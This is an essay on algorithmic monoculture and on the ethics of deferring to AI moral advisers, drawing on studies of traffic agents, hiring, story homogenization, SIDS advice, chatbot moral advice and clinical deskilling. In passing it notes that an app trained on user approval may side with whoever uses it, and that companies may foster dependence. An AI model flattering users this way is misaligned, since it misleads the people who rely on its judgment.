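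Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. People presumably differ more in how they read such a warning, and that variety helped here. Agents running on Claude and Gemini models also became more likely to avoid the recommended road, but they didn't settle on one road, so the jam was not typical of all AI agents. Varying the messages also helped. When only 5 of 20 GPT agents got the warning and the rest got plain travel times, trips averaged 65 minutes, compared with 95 when all 20 got it.

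### Two firms and one ranking

A shared program can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each human it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring.

Two firms, in random order, each hire one of three candidates. One candidate is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first two-thirds of the time, and otherwise ranks her second or third with equal probability. A program ranks her first three-quarters of the time. The recruiters' errors are independent, but the program gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows the chance that each firm hires her.

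| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their recruiters | 45.8% | 45.8% | 91.7% |
| Firm 1 uses the program | 51.0% | 42.7% | 93.8% |
| Both use the program | 43.8% | 43.8% | 87.5% |

Each firm improves its chances by switching to the program, whatever the other firm does. But if both switch, each is worse off than if neither had. If the program ranks the outstanding candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas when the firms use separate recruiters, the second often catches the first one's mistake.

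Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly intuitive conditions, such a program exists for any level of human accuracy. But not every program that beats the recruiters is like this. In the example, if the program ranked the outstanding candidate first more than five times in six, the firms would do better sharing it than using separate recruiters.

Hedden and Raghavan have since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that critics exaggerate the danger. They point out that human recruiters' errors aren't independent either. For example, many recruiters overrate attractive candidates. A single program could also combine the opinions of many recruiters, and in their simulations this worked better than leaving each firm to its own judgment. They concede that gathering those opinions might defeat the purpose of having a program. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*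 (2026) likewise concludes that sharing a program doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

People also worry that a shared program will shut some applicants out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, although they may be different people. This reply doesn't apply to the clinics, because nothing limits how many of them can follow the same wrong rule at once.

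### Stories that become more alike

A good idea, like an uncrowded road, can be worth less when many people use it. The internet café in Kenya that rented out gaming accessories would presumably have earned less if every café on the street had received the same suggestion.

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one story idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and some had no help. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness than stories by unaided writers. The usefulness score included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. The gains were largest among writers who had scored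 lowest on a test of creativity.

But the stories by writers with access to AI were more alike. On a 100-point scale of similarity in meaning, they were 0.7 to 0.9 points closer to the average story in their group. That difference is about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories, so the loss of variety was modest. Each writer had a reason to accept the help, even though it made the collection as a whole less varied for readers.

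*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with story plots from ten different AI personas, and suggests that the loss of variety comes from giving everyone the same setup. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) adds that people adapt what a model gives them, so similar answers don't necessarily lead to similar finished work.

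### Textbooks and famous experts

People have always shared sources, and a book or a famous doctor can also lead many people into the same mistake, with terrible results. According to *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), books published between 1943 and 1988 recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, on the basis of untested theory. By 1970, studies showed that babies who slept on their fronts had roughly three times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs. A systematic review at that time might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 across Europe, the USA and Australasia. Testing Treatments' *Advice on babies’ sleeping position* describes how the practice became standard in hospitals and millions of parents copied it at home.

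The popularity of the official advice also made its harm harder to see. Families whose babies were at low risk were probably more likely to follow it, which made front sleeping look safer than it was. Front sleeping multiplied the odds of death by about 3 in studies from before the advice changed, and by about 7 in later studies.

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to a single shared program is that people may stop trying alternatives. Suppose a new treatment works for 70 percent of patients, but a program drops any treatment that fails its first three patients. The program has a 2.7 percent chance (0.3³) of dropping the new treatment, and if every clinic uses that program, nobody will try the treatment again once it is dropped. Ten programs that learned from separate patients would almost certainly not all drop it. A shared program could avoid this by continuing to test treatments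 that look worse, much as search engines sometimes show results they rate lower. But patients may not want to receive the less promising treatment.

On the other hand, one correction to a shared source can reach nearly everyone. AAFP's *AAP Releases New Guidelines on Preventing SIDS* reports that the share of American babies sleeping on their fronts fell from 70 percent in 1992 to 11.3 percent in 2002, as doctors advised against the position they had once recommended. A company could correct a program's answer for all its users in a day, though a bad update would spread just as quickly. The correction also wouldn't reach parents who had already read the old answer and had no reason to ask again.

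### Wide use and machine authorship

The variance formula doesn't depend on whether the source is a machine. If 1,000 clinics copy one textbook exactly, ρ is 1, and if they use 1,000 programs with unrelated errors, it is 0. The traffic jam on road A and the firms' missed candidate also depend only on how many people use the same advice.

Machine authorship matters because it affects how many people follow the same source and how closely they follow it. A textbook author can reach millions of readers, but local doctors interpret the book and sometimes depart from it, so their patients' treatment varies more. A program can answer each patient directly. Because it words each answer for the person asking, two patients who compare plans may mistake one source's advice for two independent opinions. Developers can also vary the advice on purpose, which is hard for a textbook author. They could,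 for instance, send half the drivers down each of two roads.

A health authority could limit the damage by dividing its 1,000 clinics evenly among ten sources. If the sources' errors are unrelated, the chance that every clinic fails together falls to almost zero, though the chance that at least 100 fail together rises from 1 percent to about 9.6 percent. The authority gets much less protection than it thinks if the ten sources are programs with different names but mostly the same errors, or doctors who all learned the rule from one book.

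## Moral advice, authority and the effect on the person who follows

The patients of those thousand clinics want to get well, and most presumably wouldn't mind if somebody else did all the thinking. Moral advice can be different. Suppose a woman asks whether she should forgive her brother for never repaying a debt. She wants the right answer, but she may also want to act well, and many people think this includes seeing for oneself why an act is right. If they are correct, she could follow sound advice exactly and still fall short of acting well.

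### Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell (2012) imagines an app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions, such as whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal. He relies on Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. But he thinks there would be something wrong, or at least less than ideal, about people who simply believed Google Morals, even if the app were reliable and they knew it.

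Howell uses "deference" to mean forming a belief because someone else holds it, and keeping it for that reason. Someone who takes advice, sees the point and then holds the belief for her own reasons is no longer deferring. Howell also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. If a biologist tells a woman that fish feel pain and she decides to stop eating them, she has relied on him only for a fact. If she asks her priest how to weigh honesty against respect for her parents, and she already cares about both, he is helping her apply her own values. Deference is most troubling when she adopts a new value just because someone else holds it.

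Howell accepts that people often ought to defer. Children have to, and an adult who would otherwise do something wrong usually should. His complaint is that a person who defers can do the right thing without having the character of a good person. A generous person gives money gladly and notices when somebody needs it. An answer from the app provides neither the gladness nor the attentiveness. A man who learns from the app that he should give away a tenth of his income might do so and resent every payment. Since he doesn't know why he should give that amount, he may also not know what to do when his circumstances change.

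Needing to ask a moral question is sometimes a bad sign about the person asking. An adult who has to look up whether suffering is bad probably lacks the feelings most people have about it, whereas someone who looks up the way from New York to Boston just doesn't know the route.

None of this depends on the app being a machine. Howell makes the same point about deferring to oneself. A man with amnesia who learns he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he has forgotten his values and learns he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that view just because he once held it. His earlier self was human, sincere and as close to him as anyone could be. So if Howell is right, replacing the app with a wise friend who gives the same one-word answers wouldn't help.

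### Moral understanding

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), thinks that people who defer on a moral question lack understanding. On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. A father who knows only that he shouldn't read his daughter's diary may not know whether it is acceptable to track her phone. Hills concludes that adults have strong reasons not to defer on moral questions, although she allows that they probably should in some situations. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her contrast between a virtuous person, who is her own moral compass, and someone who merely has access to one, as a user of Google Morals would.

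Howell's app answers "yes" or "no", but a wise friend who only says "don't" leaves the father just as ignorant of the reason. Either a friend or a program can help him by explaining, and today's chatbots usually give reasons. Hills's objection therefore applies to answers without reasons, whether a person or a machine gives them. Reasons don't guarantee understanding, because the father might memorise a chatbot's explanation and still not know what to do when his daughter gets a new phone. Developers might also have selected that explanation because readers liked it.

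The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is valuable but questions whether this is a reason to disregard reliable testimony. Ignoring a good adviser doesn't in itself give someone understanding, and may leave them with neither knowledge nor understanding.

Howell has a different doubt. He imagines Urkel, who has no moral intuitions at all. Urkel gets his basic moral judgments from the app and can then reason from them and justify his conclusions as well as any philosopher. Howell also imagines Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it, but can't explain her reasons very well. Howell thinks that Ursula has something admirable that Urkel lacks. If so, even an app with perfect explanations would leave something out. (The evidence here is how philosophers react to imaginary people, and other readers may prefer Urkel.)

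### The case for asking

Paulina Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that relying on others for moral beliefs is no more problematic than relying on them for other beliefs. Her examples are much more ordinary than Howell's. In one, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's parents, who are less wealthy than Tom's, have offered less than half the cost. The couple are unsure whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents for more, so they consult a friend whose judgment they trust.

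Few people would find this disturbing, and Tom and Sara have good reasons to ask. They would save money if the answer were yes, so their judgment may be biased, and thinking longer might only help them talk themselves into it. Their friend may also be better at recognising unfairness. Sliwa suggests that someone with many siblings may have had more practice, as a doctor gets better at reading X-rays by seeing a lot of them.

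Sliwa also considers a man who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. She thinks what is clearly wrong with him is that he didn't know the answer, and that, given his ignorance, he should have phoned.

She explains other troubling cases in different ways. A woman decides that eating meat is wrong because one friend thinks so, when she could just as easily have asked a friend who disagreed. A buyer who wants to know whether his painting is a Monet has the same problem when the experts are divided, and nobody concludes that people should never ask about paintings. In another case, a daughter lets her mother make her hard decisions so that she can blame her mother afterward. The problem is the daughter's motive, and she could do the same with decisions that have nothing to do with morality.

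David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a moral duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required. Suppose a nurse wonders whether to report a colleague who has been drinking at work. On questions like this, her own judgment is right 70 percent of the time and her adviser's 90 percent. By relying on herself, she triples the risk of a wrong decision, from 10 to 30 percent. If a patient came to harm, she would find it hard to justify relying on herself by telling him that she had wanted to work it out on her own.

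Enoch's argument works equally well for a friend and an app, provided the 90 percent is accurate. Sliwa's reasons for trusting the friend are harder to apply to the app. An app won't have to pay for Tom and Sara's wedding, but if its developers trained it on users' approval, it may side with whoever is using it. A friend who wants to stay on good terms with the couple might do that too. In her later paper *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa emphasises that first-personal experience is important for moral understanding. An app may have processed thousands of accounts of unfair treatment without having experienced any. That could make its verdicts worse, but so could a friend's limited experience, and the only way to find out whose verdicts are better is to compare them.

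### Moral experts and moral realism

Comparing their answers requires some way to tell which are right. This is one reason moral expertise seems stranger than expertise in medicine or geography.

*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (Sarah McGrath, 2011) examines what people's unease about moral experts implies for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If realism is true, some people probably know more of these facts than others, and deferring to them should seem as normal as asking a geographer about a river. But many people find such deference odd. McGrath presents this as a puzzle for realists and doesn't claim to have refuted them. She endorses one reply as the most promising, while stressing how hard the puzzle is.

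Part of the explanation may be that moral advisers are hard to test. Sliwa reports McGrath's point that nobody can check a supposed expert's answers to disputed moral questions without doing some moral reasoning of their own. A clinic can count how many patients recover, but it has no similar way to check whether to tell a dying man that his son is in prison. Sliwa replies that people can't independently check their own moral judgment either, so this difficulty gives them no reason to prefer it to an expert's. Howell adds that a person can test an adviser on questions she is able to judge and then rely on the adviser for others. She could test an app on thousands of questions, but even if it answered all the easy ones correctly, she would have little evidence of how well it would answer the hard ones.

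*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, by Davia and Palmira, explains unease about moral deference by comparing it to deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If that is right, people should feel less uneasy about deferring to an adviser who is clearly a better judge than they are, whether the adviser is a person or a program.

### What moral facts depend on

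If moral realism is true and a person only wants to do the right thing, she can follow any reliable indicator of what is right. A coin that somehow always landed heads when an act was permissible would be as good a guide as a saint. She might still lack understanding or good character, but the same would be true if she asked the saint only for verdicts.

Suppose instead that what people ought to do depends on their own attitudes, such as what they would care about most after calm reflection. Then the same advice won't suit everyone. If 100 people ask whether to give up a good job to nurse a parent, and 60 would choose to do so on reflection, an app that gives everyone the same answer can be right for at most 60 of them. To do better, an adviser has to know each person, and an app could wrongly treat what holds a person's attention as what they would value on reflection.

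Howell makes the related point that it would be strange to defer to someone else about who you find attractive, because your own reactions determine the answer and you know them best.

Advice can also change the attitudes it is supposed to track. If a program keeps telling a woman that she values her family above her career, she may come to do so after a few months, and repetition will have made the advice correct. A persuasive aunt could have the same effect. People who hold this view of morality would need some way to exclude attitudes produced like this, perhaps by counting only those she would keep if she knew how she had acquired them.

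On another view, the right answer to a moral question depends on a person's actual reasoning, so there is no answer until she has thought the question through. Before then, neither an app nor a friend can find it for her. They can only help her think, for instance by pointing out that she forgave her sister for something worse.

Other philosophers deny that moral claims state facts. Emotivists think that moral claims express feelings, which would easily explain why it is odd to accept one on somebody's word. According to Sliwa, however, this view can't account for moral disagreement, and more sophisticated versions can't easily explain the oddness. She quotes Allan Gibbard, who thinks that if someone else finds a moral norm independently credible, this is, under the right conditions, a reason to accept it oneself.

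On Gibbard's view, it could matter whether an adviser is a machine, because it is doubtful that a language model can find a norm credible, as a friend can. If it can't, its answer might still be evidence of what many people find credible, since the model learned from their writing. A reader would then have reason to give the answer some weight as a summary of other people's views.

### Command and counsel

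People also follow instructions because they think that someone has the authority to give them. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguishes commands from counsel. Someone who gives a command expects others to obey simply because he wants them to. Someone who gives counsel offers reasons based on the listener's own good. People can therefore have a duty to obey a command but not to follow counsel, and Hobbes thinks it unfair to punish an adviser for counsel that one asked for. (Modern courts can be less forgiving when a company's chatbot gives wrong advice.)

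Commands and advice may both take the form "do this", so the wording doesn't distinguish them. A warehouse pick list is a command and a reflux treatment plan is advice, whether a person or a program wrote them. The experiments in which people were less willing to carry out unethical orders from an AI supervisor than from a human one suggest that machines may have less power to command, but this doesn't affect whether they can give good advice.

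Hobbes thought a good counsellor's interests must not conflict with those of the person he advises, and he was suspicious of advisers who press their advice too hard. A program's owner may have such a conflict, and so may a friend who recommends forgiving an unpaid debt because he is tired of hearing about it. Hobbes's test is therefore a good one for advice from both machines and people.

He also thought that where infallible rules exist, such as the rules of geometry in building, someone who knows them gives better advice than someone who has only experience, however much. Without such rules, he preferred the advice of the most experienced person. Meehl's studies of statistical prediction suggest that this view underrates fallible rules, but those studies compared forecasts with known outcomes, which moral questions rarely have.

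### Raz's test of authority

Joseph Raz gives a more general test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that an authority is normally justified if people conform better to the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. A homeowner, for example, has good reason to avoid an electrical fire. If she is more likely to avoid one by following an electrician's instructions than by working out the wiring herself, the electrician passes the test, at least for wiring.

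Raz thinks that an authority's directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than count as one more reason. The nurse's case shows why. Suppose she and her adviser make independent errors, and each question has two possible answers. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 34, and the adviser is right about 27 of those. If the nurse follows the advice only when she agrees with it, she will be right 70 times, the same as if she had never asked. If she always follows it, she will be right 90 times.

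Raz's test seems neutral between humans and machines, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the adviser is. A program that passes would have an authority on that kind of question that a priest who fails would lack.

In *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985), Raz also requires an authoritative directive to be, or at least be presented as, someone's view of how people should behave. A language model may not have views, though its answers often read as if it did. Even if this disqualifies it as an authority in Raz's sense, the nurse could still use it as an instrument and be right just as often.

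Raz adds a more important exception in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), which is that authority is justified only on matters where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself. The wiring is clearly such a matter, but choosing a husband may not be. Even if an app could pick someone who would make a woman slightly happier than the man she would choose, she might reasonably prefer to choose for herself. The exception applies equally to a wise aunt who arranges marriages, so it doesn't favour human advisers.

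It leaves open which matters people should decide for themselves. Hills would presumably include many moral questions and Enoch fewer. It seems sensible to give less weight to deciding for oneself when a mistake would harm other people. The woman with the unpaid debt can reasonably think it over herself, even if she gets it wrong, but the nurse's patients might prefer the nurse to ask the better judge.

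### How moral advice changes judgments

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested the effect of a chatbot's moral advice in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). They first asked ChatGPT more than once whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for and sometimes against, so it fell far short of the known reliability that Howell imagined.

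They then showed each participant one of the answers and asked for a judgment about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one version, someone could divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. In the other, someone could stop it by pushing a stranger off a bridge. Among the 767 participants in the analysis, the advice shifted opinion in both versions, and in the bridge version it changed which side the majority took. The effect was about the same when the researchers attributed the same answer to a moral adviser and didn't mention ChatGPT. Yet 80 percent of participants thought they would have given the same judgment without the advice.

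Participants were judging a strange, imaginary case on which many people have no firm view, so the advice may have had an unusually large effect. The answers also included an argument, and anyone convinced by it was not deferring in Howell's sense. But in a later study by the same researchers, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, participants followed advice with and without reasons about equally readily. This was again true when the advice appeared under the name of a moral adviser.

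Bad reasons, however, do seem to put people off. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite an experiment by Landes and others (2026) in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when it was badly justified. The two results are compatible, because people who see no reason can assume that there is a good one, while a bad reason suggests that there isn't. If so, people check the reasons they are given but don't much mind if there are none.

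Some philosophers hope that people will be more careful with machines. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman fear that AI will erode practical wisdom by taking over everyday judgments. Yang (2026) replies in *Against Moral Deference* that machines can't bear moral responsibility, so people can't hand their judgment over to them and have an incentive to stay involved. That is a good reason, but it doesn't show that people will stay involved. Most of the people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o in the experiment by Luettgau and colleagues later said they had followed its advice. Yang's argument is more convincing about Sliwa's daughter, who wants somebody to blame and so may find a program less useful than her mother.

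### Whether followers lose their skill

People who regularly defer may become worse at judging for themselves. The best-known recent evidence of this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

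The study was observational and compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else may have changed. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres were also busier in the second period, when they performed 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas anyway. If AI was the cause, the doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to being prompted, which could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

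Finding adenomas is very different from deciding whether to forgive a brother. A loss of moral skill would be harder to detect, since no laboratory test can confirm which judgments were right.

Human advisers could have the same effect. A doctor who always worked beside a sharp-eyed colleague might stop looking so carefully, and the Polish study had no comparison group of doctors working this way. A driver whose husband always gives directions probably learns the roads no better than one who uses a navigation app. Sliwa describes Maria, a timid woman who loses all self-confidence and lets her husband make every moral decision. Sliwa thinks Maria has given up as an agent, and that it would be just as troubling if her husband also decided what she wore and ate. Some religious leaders have encouraged this kind of dependence in thousands of followers.

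A program may still cause more dependence than most friends do, because it is always available. Suppose someone faces ten small moral questions a week. A friend might have the patience to discuss one of them, so she would still get practice on the other nine, but a chatbot will answer all ten. Friends also ask for advice in return, so she gets practice on their problems. A friend may get tired of the questions and ask what she thinks, whereas a company that earns more when people use its program has little reason to discourage her from asking.

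Akbulut and colleagues asked 992 people to talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. For some of them, the model had information from a survey or from earlier conversations. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than this personalisation did. Asking the AI for advice could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other people. But the study lasted only five days, and no group talked to a human adviser instead. A better test of dependence would be to give some people a chatbot and others a human mentor for several months, then take both away and ask everyone to judge some new cases and explain their judgments.

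### Advisers that inspire

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue that, to avoid dependence, artificial moral advisers should inspire people to think instead of telling them what to do. A man can tell his friend that it is raining, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. She learns that it is raining either way, but her belief depends on his word only in the first case. Similarly, a program could tell a diner to order the vegan pizza, or it could ask her why someone might choose it over the steak.

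The important difference is whether the diner treats the output as something to consider or something to obey. Phrasing alone doesn't determine this, because a question like "Are you sure you want the steak?" can work as an order, and a blunt claim can start someone thinking. The researchers count a person as morally improved only if her motives improve, so doing the right thing on instruction isn't enough. They also ask what happens when the adviser is no longer available. If she goes back to her earlier choices, the adviser hasn't improved her.

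Landes and colleagues therefore reject programs that would make people's moral decisions for them. They also criticise programs that apply values the user entered in advance. Such a program resembles the priest who helps a woman weigh honesty against respect for her parents, except that it might never prompt her to question those values. They prefer a "Socratic" adviser, which mainly asks questions.

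This kind of adviser doesn't need to be reliable, or even to understand what it produces. In one example, a biologist's colleague jokes, as he always does, that she has messed up her statistics. She thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake, though he knew nothing about it. A language model could help in the same way, so it matters less whether its output counts as testimony. But people still have to take that output seriously enough to think about it, and they need to be able to recognise a bad argument. The participants who changed their minds about the trolley might have been led just as easily by questions.

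Landes and colleagues acknowledge that thinking through moral questions is tiring and sometimes unpleasant. Users might switch to a program that just gives them the answer, and a company that wants to keep them may provide one.

Asking questions is also sometimes the wrong response. Tom and Sara asked their friend partly because they didn't trust their own reasoning about money, so a program that helped them reason further might only help them find excuses. The nurse may have to decide before her colleague's next shift. If the man at the lake phones about his suit, a good friend will tell him to save the child at once, and a good program should too.
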